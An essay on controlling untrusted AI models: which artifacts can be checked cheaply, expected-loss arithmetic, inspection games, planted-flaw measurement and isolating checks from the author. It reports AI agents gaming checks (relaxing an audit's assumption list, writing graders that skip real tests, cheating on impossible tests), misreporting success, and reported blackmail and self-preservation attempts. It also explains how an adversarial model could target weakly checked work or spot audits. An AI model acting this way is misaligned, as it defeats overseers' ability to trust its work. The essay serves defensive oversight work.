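# Which work from an untrusted AI model can be checked cheaply and accepted safely

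## What an untrusted model hands over, and when checking is easier than making

An untrusted model is a capable AI model whose work people handle as if it might be deliberately and subtly wrong. An organisation can treat a model this way without any evidence against it, because it has no good way to rule out the possibility. Good behaviour in tests provides only limited reassurance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), written on behalf of more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, reports that models can now often detect when someone is testing them, and that some models in controlled experiments have tried blackmail or tried to preserve themselves.

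An AI control protocol is a set of rules designed to keep the use of an untrusted model safe even if the model works against its users. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes such protocols as safety measures "robust to intentional subversion by AI systems". They range from ordinary cyber security to AI monitors and human auditors.

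An artifact is any piece of work the model hands over, and someone has to accept or refuse it. A subtly bad artifact looks acceptable but contains a harmful flaw, whether by mistake or on purpose. The choice depends on how much human time and computing it takes to decide, and on how much harm a subtly bad artifact would do if it were accepted.

### The kinds of artifact

Suppose a company runs a program that pays invoices, and the program has paid some of them twice. An untrusted model asked to help could hand over any of these:

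| Artifact | Example | A subtly bad version |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: a precise statement of what a program or proof must establish | For every invoice number, the ledger holds at most one payment | Sets no limit on the amount, so one payment of ten times the sum satisfies it |
| Formal proof: a derivation in a language that lets a computer check each step | A derivation showing that the payment routine meets the specification | Covers only invoices in one currency |
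| Test: a small program that runs other code and compares the result with the right one | Submits an invoice twice and expects a refusal the second time | Passes whether or not the refusal comes |
| Patch: a change to existing source code | Looks up the invoice number before each payment | Treats "0042" and "42" as different invoices |
| Configuration change: a new setting for software already in use | Raises the sum that needs a manager's approval from $1,000 to $5,000 for one supplier | Raises it for every supplier |
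| Written report: an account in ordinary language | Explains how the duplicate payments happened | Contains only true sentences and omits one of the duplicates |

### Why checking can cost less

To check a finished sudoku, a reader confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes holds the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are still in place. Finding the solution may have taken an hour of false starts, but the reader does not have to repeat them. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a 2025 essay on his own site, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this gap between the work of solving and the work of checking "asymmetry of verification".

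The gap is far wider for factoring. A computer can multiply two large primes instantly, but recovering them from the product is so hard that the RSA encryption scheme relies on that difficulty. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number that divides RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number that nobody had publicly factored. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that he said almost nothing about his method, apart from a remark about "good old paper and pencil". Anyone could still check his answer by doing the division.

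Factoring a large number can take far more computing than checking the factors. RSA-250, the previous record, took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core, spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on that record, told Scientific American that he would expect RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computing. The earlier method would therefore need something like 8,000 core-years to find the factors, while checking them takes one division. The RSA-260 record lasted 16 days. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored the larger RSA-896 using the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors. A single multiplication confirms that answer too, whether or not one trusts the model.

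A partial check takes even less work but gives correspondingly less assurance. In *New RSA number factored*, the consultant John D. Cook prints RSA-260 with both its factors. The factors end in 581 and 379, and the product of those endings, 220,199, has the same last three digits as RSA-260. Cook describes this kind of consistency check in *Automation and Validation* as necessary but not sufficient. A wrong pair of factors could pass it by luck, and anyone choosing false factors on purpose could make them pass.

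Some answers that look slow to check can be checked quickly if the solver supplies a certificate, which is extra data that lets a simple program confirm the answer. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that the prover can produce a certificate that others verify quickly. The same is true of linear programming, which means finding the best plan under constraints such as budgets and capacities. With a certificate, a phone could confirm that no plan is better than the one a powerful machine found.

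Wei is clear that checking is not always easier than making. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking an essay may well take longer than writing it, and a new diet that takes a sentence to propose could take years to evaluate. Once there is an answer key or a thorough set of tests, each further solution takes almost no effort to check. But someone has to prepare the key or tests first, and it should not be the untrusted model.

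### One example or every case

As an example, Wei writes that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can verify that photos load, but can't establish by browsing that the site never shows a private photo to a stranger.

If crash(*x*) means that a program crashes on input *x*, then ∃*x* crash(*x*), the statement that some input crashes it, is an existence claim. Running the program on one such input and seeing it crash proves the claim. The statement ∀*x* ¬crash(*x*), that no input crashes it, is a claim about all cases. Cook asks of attempts to show that something does not exist, "how do you know whether you've looked hard enough?" A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and trying them all at a billion runs a second would take about 10²² years.

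Testing catches many ordinary mistakes because they affect a lot of inputs. If a bug affects one input in a thousand, the probability that 10,000 random tests all miss it is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If it affects only one input out of 2¹²⁸, the same number of tests will almost certainly miss it. Accidental bugs are sometimes that narrow, but an author who wants a flaw to survive testing can make it that narrow every time.

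Most claims that an artifact is safe are claims about all cases. The invoice patch has to stop duplicates for every pair of invoices and leave the rest of the program's behavior unchanged. The new approval limit is safe only if no supplier can use it to collect money the company does not owe. A specification is good enough only if the company would be content with every program that satisfies it. A reader can confirm every sentence of the written report and still not learn about a duplicate payment that the report omits. Claims of danger tend to be claims that at least one bad case exists, so a bug report that includes the triggering input is easy to check.

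A claim about all cases can sometimes be checked with little work. If there are only a few cases, each can be tried, so a setting with eight possible values needs eight trials. Sometimes there is a certificate, such as a proof, that can be checked instead. No general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it computes a given function. But a program called a proof checker can verify, step by step, whether a given text is a valid proof that it does. The author then has to supply a proof, and the checker inspects that proof rather than testing every input.

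### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano have argued over whether checking is generally easier than making, and what that implies for delegating work to AI.

Wentworth started from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check. Wentworth objects that people extend this intuition to problems outside NP, when it applies only to problems that are already easy to check. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Writing such a program is trivial, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

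Christiano answered that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and gets one that is barely taller than that, can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts, and gets one that halts only if its search finds a contradiction in arithmetic, can ask for a simpler program. Many websites already refuse raw HTML from users, because harmful HTML is hard to tell from harmless HTML, and accept a simpler markup instead. Christiano also thinks the intuition that checking is easier than making comes more from everyday life than from complexity theory. Reviewing papers is easier than writing them, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit.

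Wentworth thinks the problem is adversaries. A safety checker has to handle every input, and an adversary can search for the ones it handles badly. Sending back hard cases removes only the artifacts that *look* hard to check. An adversary who can fool the checking procedure may also be able to fool the person running it, so that the artifact looks easy and nobody sends it back. Wentworth explains the everyday examples in the same way. Reviewing a paper is easy because reviewers do not have to catch every problem, and catching fraud is easy if it is acceptable to miss most of it.

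Christiano conceded that an attacker can put all their effort into one spot while a defender has to cover the whole surface, and that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software. But he replied that delegation needs only a meaningful probability of catching a bad artifact. He also applied the asymmetry between making and checking to the search for flaws. A security hole may be very hard to find, but once someone points it out, others can usually confirm it with little effort, if necessary by carrying out the attack. AI systems could point out these holes. He asked for examples of software flaws that remain hard to recognise even after someone has pointed them out. He said that entries he had seen from a contest for innocent-looking malicious C code did not qualify, since laypeople could follow the trick once it was explained.

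Wentworth doubted that the shortage of examples proves much, since people would mostly fail to notice such flaws if they were common. He offered juries as indirect evidence, because their unreliability suggests that one lawyer can point out a real flaw in the other's case without the jurors being able to tell that it is real. Another participant objected that juries may be unreliable for other reasons, which seems right. Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees, so people can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm and see how many they find at each level.

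A third person in the exchange gave the reply that matters most for accepting work. Suppose an AI points out a flaw, the organisation fixes it, and the AI points out another. The organisation can easily confirm each round, but however many rounds it completes, it can't conclude that the artifact is now free of flaws, which is what it wanted to know.

Distinguishing the two sorts of claim resolves much of the disagreement. "There is a flaw here" is an existence claim, so an organisation can take it from a source it does not trust and confirm it with little effort. "I looked and found nothing" is a claim about all cases, and is only as reliable as the searcher is skilled and honest. Christiano's scheme therefore depends on a searcher at least good enough to find what the author hid, and willing to report it. Casper and Mindermann say that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems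 that do such overseeing, which they call a core research gap. UK AISI holds that control methods do not reliably scale past the level of AI capability at which the task becomes too hard for human auditors. Sending work back is still useful, and it works best when the organisation requires positive grounds for acceptance, such as a proof or a deliberately simple design, because Wentworth's adversary could exploit a rule that accepts work whenever nobody finds anything wrong.

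### What bears on the harm

A meaningful chance of catching each flaw is enough only if the organisation can tolerate the flaws it misses. Expected loss depends on both the chance of missing a flaw and the damage it does, and that damage depends on whether the artifact runs, what it can access, and whether anyone can undo its effects.

A proof or a written report does nothing until somebody relies on it, whereas patches and tests are code that runs. People forget this about tests because tests never reach the customer, but they run on a developer's machine or a build server, often with whatever access that machine has.

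The permissions given to running code determine what it can touch. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from four other countries, warns that the privileges an organisation gives an AI agent "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". It describes an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to. If it had been able to write only where patches go, it could not have changed the logs.

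Lost logs are another reason to consider reversibility separately. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before steps such as deleting critical records. They also advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Containment here means measures such as sandboxes, staged release and rollback, which limit the harm an artifact can do after someone has accepted it. Rollback restores the artifact's previous version but may not undo what the newer version has already done. The company in the invoice example can restore its old approval limit in seconds, but doing so won't recover the payments made in the meantime.

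## Estimating checking cost and harm before accepting anything

Before an organisation accepts anything from an untrusted model, it can estimate whether the work is worth having, given what checking costs and how much damage a bad artifact could do. Suppose it checks every artifact and accepts those that pass. The expected value per artifact is then

(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*V* − *c* − *q*·*m*·*r*·*H*

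| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | Value of a good artifact | $500 |
| *c* | Checking cost | $50 |
| *q* | Chance that an artifact is subtly bad | 1% |
| *f* | False-rejection rate: the share of good artifacts that the check refuses | 0 |
| *m* | Miss rate: the share of subtly bad artifacts that the check lets through | 10% |
| *H* | Harm from one bad artifact if nothing limits it | $1,000,000 |
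| *r* | Share of that harm left after containment | 1 (no containment) |

In this example, 99% of artifacts are good and worth $500 each, which averages $495 per artifact, and each check costs $50. One artifact in a thousand is bad and gets past the check (1% × 10%). At a million dollars each, these cost an average of $1,000 per artifact, so the organisation loses $555 per artifact on average. It would lose nothing by refusing everything, so on these invented figures it should refuse.

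If the check missed 0.1% of bad artifacts instead of 10%, the average loss would fall from $1,000 to $10 and the result would be +$435. Keeping the original check but limiting the harm to 1% of *H*, for instance through staged release, would give the same result.

Accepting the same work unchecked would lose $9,505 per artifact. The 10% check removes most of that loss but still isn't good enough. But for a report that could do at most $1,000 of harm, the check isn't worth its price, because accepting unchecked yields $485 per artifact and checking yields $444.

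*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives cut-offs for a simpler case, in which checking always reveals whether an AI's answer is correct. Checking is better than ignoring the answer if the chance that it is correct is at least *c*/*V*, and better than trusting it if that chance is at most 1 − *c*/*H*. With the figures above, the cut-offs are 10% and 99.995%, so even slight doubt about an answer justifies a $50 check when a million dollars is at stake.

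### Finding the figures

Checking cost is the easiest to measure. *GDPval* (2025), which compares AI models with professionals on realistic work tasks, estimates that an expert takes 109 minutes on average to review one AI deliverable, at an average cost of $86. Doing the task takes an expert 404 minutes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that if someone reviews every output, the work can't become more than about 3.7 times faster, however good the model is. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, uses the same ratio to decide which work is worth delegating. Extracting fields from documents is worth delegating even when someone reviews every output, but judgement-heavy work isn't, because checking it takes nearly as much effort as deciding.

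A lower miss rate usually takes more checking. Lijo borrows a model from search theory in which the probability that a checker has missed a flaw after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is 5 minutes, reaching a 10% miss rate takes 11.5 minutes and reaching 0.1% takes 34.5. Cutting *m* a hundredfold therefore triples the checking time. If that also tripled *c* to $150, the example's result would still be +$335. But the formula relies on the assumption that anyone who keeps looking eventually finds the flaw, and a checker who wouldn't recognise a flaw will miss it however long they look. The formula therefore underestimates the miss rate for deliberately hidden flaws.

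False rejections can use up much of the value. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 AI models pairs of hardware modules, one correct and one buggy, and asked for a separate verdict on each module. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. A false-rejection rate of 59% would cut the +$435 in the example to about +$143. The two rates need to be read together, because a check that rejects everything also misses no flaws.

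A low miss rate on one kind of work does not carry over to another. Mahmud's modules were small and came with a specification. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers on software changes, the best systems missed about 67% of the known defects.

Harm (*H*) is the hardest figure to estimate. An organisation that can't estimate it can instead calculate the value of *H* at which its decision would change. In the example, with a 10% miss rate and no containment, that value is $445,000. Judging whether a bad artifact could do more damage than that is often easier than estimating the damage itself. Lijo recommends a similar break-even figure for claims about time saved, because readers can then compare it with their own stakes.

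### How small risks add up

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a miss on each artifact adds up over many artifacts. The probability of at least one miss among *n* artifacts is 1 − (1 − *qm*)^*n*. With *q* = 1% and *m* = 10%, it reaches 63% after 1,000 artifacts. With *m* = 0.1% instead, it is about 1%.

This calculation treats artifacts as independent, but those from a single model may not be. A model that mishandles time zones, for example, could put the same flaw into forty patches, and a reviewer who missed the first would probably miss the rest. This correlation doesn't change the expected number of misses, but it makes many misses at once more likely.

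The two remedies that came out equal at +$435 also differ in risk at high volume. Over 1,000 artifacts, either one leaves an expected loss of $10,000, but the better check leaves about a 1% chance of losing a million dollars, while containment leaves a 63% chance of at least one miss, at $10,000 each. A company that would go bankrupt from a million-dollar loss should prefer containment, even though the formula gives both remedies the same value because it uses only averages.

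### An author who chooses when to cheat

Multiplying *q* by *m* assumes that flaws land where they land by chance. An adversary can decide which artifacts to spoil and how.

Suppose that 90% of an organisation's patches go to code where the check misses 1% of flaws, and 10% go to code where it misses 91%. The average miss rate is 10%, as in the example. If the model still spoils 1% of its patches, but all of them are in the badly checked code, the check misses 91% of the spoiled patches and the result drops from −$555 to −$8,655.

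Real checks can be this uneven. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), an AI reviewer caught 11 of 27 planted defects. It caught five of the six misnamed reporting frameworks, but only one of the five defects in generated code and one of the nine in style conventions. The samples are small, but an author who knew of such a pattern and wanted to hide a flaw would put it in the code.

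The model could also hand over honest work for a year and then spoil the one configuration change that matters, so *q* is very hard to estimate from its record. One way around this is to calculate how large *q* can be before accepting the work stops being worthwhile. With no false rejections, this limit is (*V* − *c*)/(*V* + *m*·*r*·*H*). In the example, the limit is 0.45% with the 10% check, 30% with the 0.1% check, and 88% with the 0.1% check and containment to 1% of the harm, so the last arrangement depends very little on the model's honesty.

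Inspection games are the branch of game theory that deals with this kind of opponent. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines them as models of an inspector with limited resources who verifies that another party follows agreed rules, when that party may gain by breaking them. The paper distinguishes these games from quality control, where nobody acts strategically.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If inspectors checked everyone, everyone would pay and the checks would bring in no fines, but if they checked nobody, nobody would pay. In equilibrium, both sides therefore behave randomly. The inspection rate depends on the passengers' payoffs, since they are indifferent between paying and cheating when the chance of a check times the fine equals the fare. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine (invented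 figures), this means checking 5% of passengers. The cheating rate depends on the transport company's payoffs, since the company is indifferent between checking and not checking when the expected fine equals the cost of a check. If a check costs €1.20, this happens when 2% of passengers cheat.

Doubling the fine in this model halves the inspection rate that keeps passengers indifferent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar trade-off in a game between an AI that solves problems and an AI that audits it. A harsher penalty for the solver lowers the equilibrium audit rate, because auditors who rarely find anything have less reason to look. It doesn't change the equilibrium rate of misbehaviour, which depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs.

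An inspector can do better by committing to a plan in advance. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a larger number of periods, and the other party can count them. If the inspector commits to the random equilibrium plan, the other party behaves legally as long as inspections remain. This is a reason for an organisation to fix its audit rate beforehand and keep it from drifting down after a clean year. It is also a reason to select each artifact for audit independently, because a model can track how much of a monthly quota is left.

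Deterrence also needs a low enough miss rate. In a model of arms-control verification, Avenhaus finds that the inspected state will comply only if the miss rate is below 1/(1 + *d*/*b*), where *d* is its gain from undetected cheating and *b* its loss if caught. If the gain is nine times the loss, the miss rate must be below 10%. Nobody can look up *d* and *b* for an AI model, and retraining or withdrawal may not deter it, so an organisation shouldn't count on deterrence when it sets *m*.

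Random audits do little against a single bad artifact unless they deter the model from cheating. If a thorough audit covers 5% of artifacts and never fails, a model that cheats once still escapes it 95% of the time. A model that cheats 60 times has about a 5% chance of never being audited on a bad artifact. Random audits can therefore expose repeated cheating, but an artifact that could do a million dollars of harm by itself always needs the thorough check. Avenhaus notes a related result from arms control, that inspectors should put more effort where a violator has more to gain, and that violations also concentrate there.

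Cheats gain a further advantage if they can recognise an inspection. Munich's treasurer complained in 1997 that the ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests one reason is that habitual fare dodgers often spot the inspectors before any check. Models can often tell when someone is testing them, so audited work should look the same to the model as any other work.

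The model's record can also lead a reviewer to check less. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short financial briefs, with the cost of each lookup and of a missed error written into its instructions. Wrong figures appeared in 30% of the drafts. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Also telling the reviewer to treat claims about track record as unverified made little difference. A model that behaves well for long enough could lead its reviewers to check less in the same way.

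### Measuring the miss rate with planted flaws

How often checks miss ordinary mistakes is little guide to how often they miss deliberate ones, so the organisation has to measure *m* on work that someone has made bad on purpose. It takes artifacts that it has good reason to think are sound, puts a known flaw into each, mixes them with ordinary submissions and counts how many get through. It also has to keep a register of the flawed artifacts so that none reaches production.

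*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) shows how the records can work. A model planted five errors of different types in each of 30 artifacts, for a total of 30 critical, 60 major and 60 minor errors. A record made when each error was planted gives its location, the original and altered text, its severity and the correct answer. An organisation that borrows this method should not have the untrusted model plant the errors, because it could make them easy to find.

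A planted flaw should count as caught only if the checker correctly identifies it. In Mahmud's study, the weakest model flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the defect in only 41%. A reviewer that rejects work for bad reasons will flag some planted flaws by accident, but a careful author could avoid whatever triggers its rejections.

A perfect score is stronger evidence when more flaws were planted. If the check's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it catches all *n* planted flaws is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *m* gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same bound for the rate of drug side effects. After five planted flaws with no misses, the bound is about 45%, because a check that misses 45% of flaws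 would still catch five in a row one time in twenty. After 300, it is about 1%. For large *n*, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

| Plants, all caught | 95% upper bound on *m* | Example's result at that bound, no containment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | −$4,055 |
| 66 | 4.4% | about $0 |
| 300 | 1% | +$345 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | +$435 |

At GDPval's figure of $86 per review, having human experts check 300 planted flaws would cost $25,800, and 3,000 would cost $258,000. Running them through an automatic check costs far less, though someone still has to write them. When humans do the reviewing, an organisation may find it cheaper to improve containment than to demonstrate a very low miss rate.

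The bound applies only to the kinds of flaw the organisation planted, and an adversary would use the kind that the checks catch least often. If the organisation spreads 300 planted flaws evenly over ten kinds, each kind gets 30, and even catching all 30 only lowers the bound for that kind to 9.5%.

Planted bugs also have to be hard enough to find. Mahmud compared real bugs, made by AI code generators, with artificial ones that changed a single operator, much as mutation testing does. On the same 42 designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that artificial bugs are easier to spot because they change one visible token, while real ones sit in code that a model generated to look right. The real bugs were unintentional, and deliberate sabotage could be even harder to spot.

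Human reviewers' miss rates are harder to estimate because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the searches, and 30% when targets appeared in 1% of them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices. These are visual searches, and code review may differ, but a miss rate measured on a batch where half the artifacts contain planted flaws is probably too low. Planting one flaw per hundred artifacts is more realistic, but an organisation would then need 30,000 artifacts to include 300 planted flaws.

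Regular planting can also make reviewers better. Airport scanners in many countries project fictitious weapons into images of passengers' bags and tell the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the idea on students searching for letters in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). Scattering extra trials with a known target among the ordinary ones helped the students find rare targets. But when they were looking for two letters and the extra trials contained only one of them, they improved only at finding that one.

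Nobody can plant an attack that nobody has thought of, so even a perfect score on 3,000 plants doesn't show whether the check would catch one. The organisation can allow for such attacks explicitly in its estimate of *m*. If the check misses 1% of the flaws on its list, and 5% of bad artifacts would use an attack that is not on the list and always gets through, the overall miss rate is about 6%. The result in the example then falls from +$345 to −$150, and testing more plants of the familiar kinds can't bring it back above zero. Containing the harm to 1% of its original size raises the result to +$439, because a measure such as a spending limit can cap the loss even from an attack that nobody foresaw.

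## Keeping the checks out of the author's reach

A check's measured miss rate no longer applies if the model can change the check or its settings after the measurement. Suppose the organisation uses the better check from the running example, which misses 0.1% of subtly bad artifacts, but the model alters the check to pass a share *a* of the bad artifacts. The effective miss rate is then *a* + (1 − *a*)*m*, where *m* is the measured rate. If *a* is 10%, the effective rate is 10.1%, and the result falls from +$435 to −$564 per artifact, slightly worse than with the original 10% check. The result stays positive only if *a* is below about 4.4%.

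A model that can alter the check at will can make *a* equal to 1, so that every bad artifact passes. The average loss is then $9,555, which is the loss from accepting everything unchecked plus $50 for a useless check. Passing a check is evidence that an artifact is good only if bad artifacts pass less often than good ones, which is no longer true when the author can make anything pass.

An author controls a check if it wrote the check, can edit it, or can change a setting that the check reads. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes an agent that built practice coding tasks and the programs that graded them. Passing became "deceptively easy", and in early runs the agent often wrote graders that did not run the real tests.

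People can also lose the benefit of a sound check if they rely on the author to report the result. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software and prove properties of it. In one early round, an agent could not complete some proofs, so it suppressed the failures and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's written instructions. The agent stopped using that method, but the behaviour came back in another form.

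To avoid all this, an organisation can review its specifications and check settings once, then freeze them so the model cannot change them. It reruns every gate (an automatic check that an artifact must pass before acceptance) from a clean state, under an account the model cannot use. It looks at the code and its history in the repository instead of the model's description of the work. Finally, it lists what it still trusts.

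### Freezing specifications and settings

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, built a pipeline along these lines in which AI agents write all the code and proofs. Philipp assumes that any agent may make mistakes or try to pass checks it should fail. The pipeline checks answers from solvers, which are programs that search for a solution to a set of constraints. If a solver reports that no solution exists (for example, that there is no way to attack a system), the pipeline accepts the answer only if the solver supplies a certificate and a separate checking program accepts it. Agents also wrote the checking programs, with proofs that these programs never accept a false certificate. A human decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but nobody reviews the code or the proofs.

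Before Philipp freezes a specification, a human checks that it matches the intent, and separate AI agents search for counterexamples. Each counterexample becomes a test case that the checker must reject. An agent that later finds the specification unworkable can report the problem with evidence but cannot edit the specification.

Review has to come before freezing, because freezing a specification also preserves its mistakes. One specification, for a step that translates programs into solver queries, failed four of its six reviews, even though the pipeline's own validator had reported full success every time. In the fourth review, the reviewer produced a false claim that the whole pipeline accepted.

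Everything else that decides a verdict needs the same protection, including pass thresholds, the instructions given to an AI reviewer, and the list of assumptions on which a proof may rest. An incident involving such a list occurred in the project described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026). MIP\* = RE is a theorem in quantum complexity theory, and AI agents took 63 days to write a 126,367-line computer-checked proof of one of its main components. An automatic audit traced every assumption behind selected theorems and compared them with an approved list. The audit had been able to block changes since 15 April 2026.

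On 20 May, the audit failed because one theorem depended on an unfinished proof. An agent working on the repair relaxed the list of allowed assumptions to make the audit pass. Another audit detected the change fourteen minutes later. The project restored the list and completed the missing proof, and the relaxed list never reached the main branch, the version everyone builds on.

Lu and colleagues report this as the only recorded instance in 2,778 commits (saved changes), which suggests the behaviour was rare, although other cases may have gone unnoticed. Trust in the finished theorem doesn't depend on how rare it was, because outsiders can rerun the audit on a clean copy, and a separate tool called Comparator checks the proof against a statement kept in another repository. But for those fourteen minutes the audit's verdict on that branch couldn't be trusted, even though the audit itself was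 sound, because the agent could edit the list it used.

Frozen files sometimes have to change. Over about a month, the same project merged 74 commits that updated agent instructions, review prompts and automatic checks, mostly because agents had found new ways to satisfy a check without doing the mathematics. Agents may propose such changes, but the AI reviewer loads its instructions from the protected main branch, so it reviews any proposal to weaken those instructions under the existing version.

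A written rule against an action is a poor substitute for a mechanism that blocks it. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared the two by putting a 278-word file of rules into small repositories and running coding agents there with permission prompts switched off. Some tasks included a temptation, such as a forbidden route into a service. In 90 steps behind a gate that blocked forbidden requests, agents attempted such requests five times, twice with the rules file present, and the gate stopped every attempt. In 45 runs without a gate, forbidden requests reached the service seven times. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, none of those 45 runs included the rules file, so the study doesn't show how much the file would have helped by itself.

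Instructions can make a large difference to a model that is inclined to follow them. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. The model cheated on 22 of 60 tasks, but on only one after Ghosh added a sentence forbidding it. Such a sentence is easy to add and worth including, but an organisation that treats a model as untrusted can't rely on it to obey.

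### Rerunning the gates somewhere else

A clean rerun removes anything the author left behind, such as altered tools or saved results. In Philipp's pipeline, before integrating any work, a separate agent rebuilds everything from scratch, compares the resulting programs bit for bit with the author's, and runs all the tests again. It often writes a new counterexample too.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write programs and prove them correct, goes further by discarding every edit outside the regions that the agent had permission to write. Its grader inserts only those regions into a fresh copy of the project, so nobody has to find the other edits. The permitted regions can still contain cheating, so the grader also compares the assumptions behind each proof with an approved list and screens for other ways of making a proof trivial. Of the specifications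 that the strongest agent failed to complete, the grader had rejected 14% as cheating.

Rerunning the checks takes mostly computing time. In Philipp's study, certifying and validating all 3,726 solver queries took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as the original verification. That is much less work than a human review, and the organisation can repeat it for every version.

The account that runs the gates matters as much as the clean copy. SLSA's *Build*, part of a standard for protecting the software supply chain, grades records of how software was built. At level 1 a record exists, but it is "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2 a hosted platform creates and signs it. At level 3 the platform also keeps the signing keys away from user-defined build steps and prevents one run from influencing another. A model's statement that its tests passed is comparable to level 1. According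 to SLSA, level 2 deters people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could be fired. A model may not respond to those risks, so an organisation should aim for level 3.

A rerun also executes the author's code, and the gate's account may have access to passwords or other secrets. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that when the company's own coding agent submits a change, the automatic workflows wait by default until a human has looked at it and approved the run. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the files that define those workflows. If a repository requires approvals, one from the person who asked for the work doesn't count. Only an administrator can turn off the wait, and GitHub warns that doing so may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

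The isolation itself also needs to be checked. Dhuri ran each agent in a container with a restricted network and hid the tests from it, but mistakenly left access keys for four AI companies where every agent could read them. One run printed all four keys, though no agent used another company's key.

### Looking at the work instead of the report

An author's report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, told Dhuri that the task was complete and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did. A reader who had only the agent's report would have accepted all 11. The agent's own tests had passed, but it had followed a written rule that conflicted with the tasks, adding a requirement they did not contain. The 11 steps come from only four repositories, and Dhuri ran each case once, so another run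 could give a very different rate.

Ghosh found models more willing to admit cheating. Three Claude models cheated 55 times in the main study, and they disclosed the cheat every time Ghosh asked for a final report. Sonnet and Opus were responsible for 52 of those cheats and mentioned none of them without being asked. A final report is therefore worth asking for, but one that admits nothing is weak evidence that the author didn't cheat, since an author with something to hide would write the same.

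Philipp saw one such false report, from an agent instructed to deceive the gates. The agent changed trusted code and then stated in its final report that it had created nothing, but the change was still visible in the repository. Because the agent was following instructions, the case is little evidence of how often agents lie without being told to.

To check the repository, the organisation uses its own tools to compare the versions before and after the work and list every changed file. For actions that leave no trace in the files, it needs a log that the model can't edit. Ghosh's system copies the agent's files only after the agent's container has stopped, and a program outside the container signs a record of every command the agent ran. In Ghosh's study, an AI judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the protected record caught 27. Ghosh concludes that the record can't replace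 a judge, but that a judge should read the record rather than a transcript the agent could have altered.

### Listing what is still trusted

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a check's result to be reliable. For the invoice program, it might include the specification, the proof checker, the compiler, the ledger database, and the account that runs the gates. Listing these parts doesn't make them safer, but it helps the organisation see where to direct its remaining effort.

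The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, publish such a list in *What the Proofs Assume*. It includes about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel and several functions that manage the hardware. According to the project's website, "manual validation and scrutiny can focus" on these assumptions.

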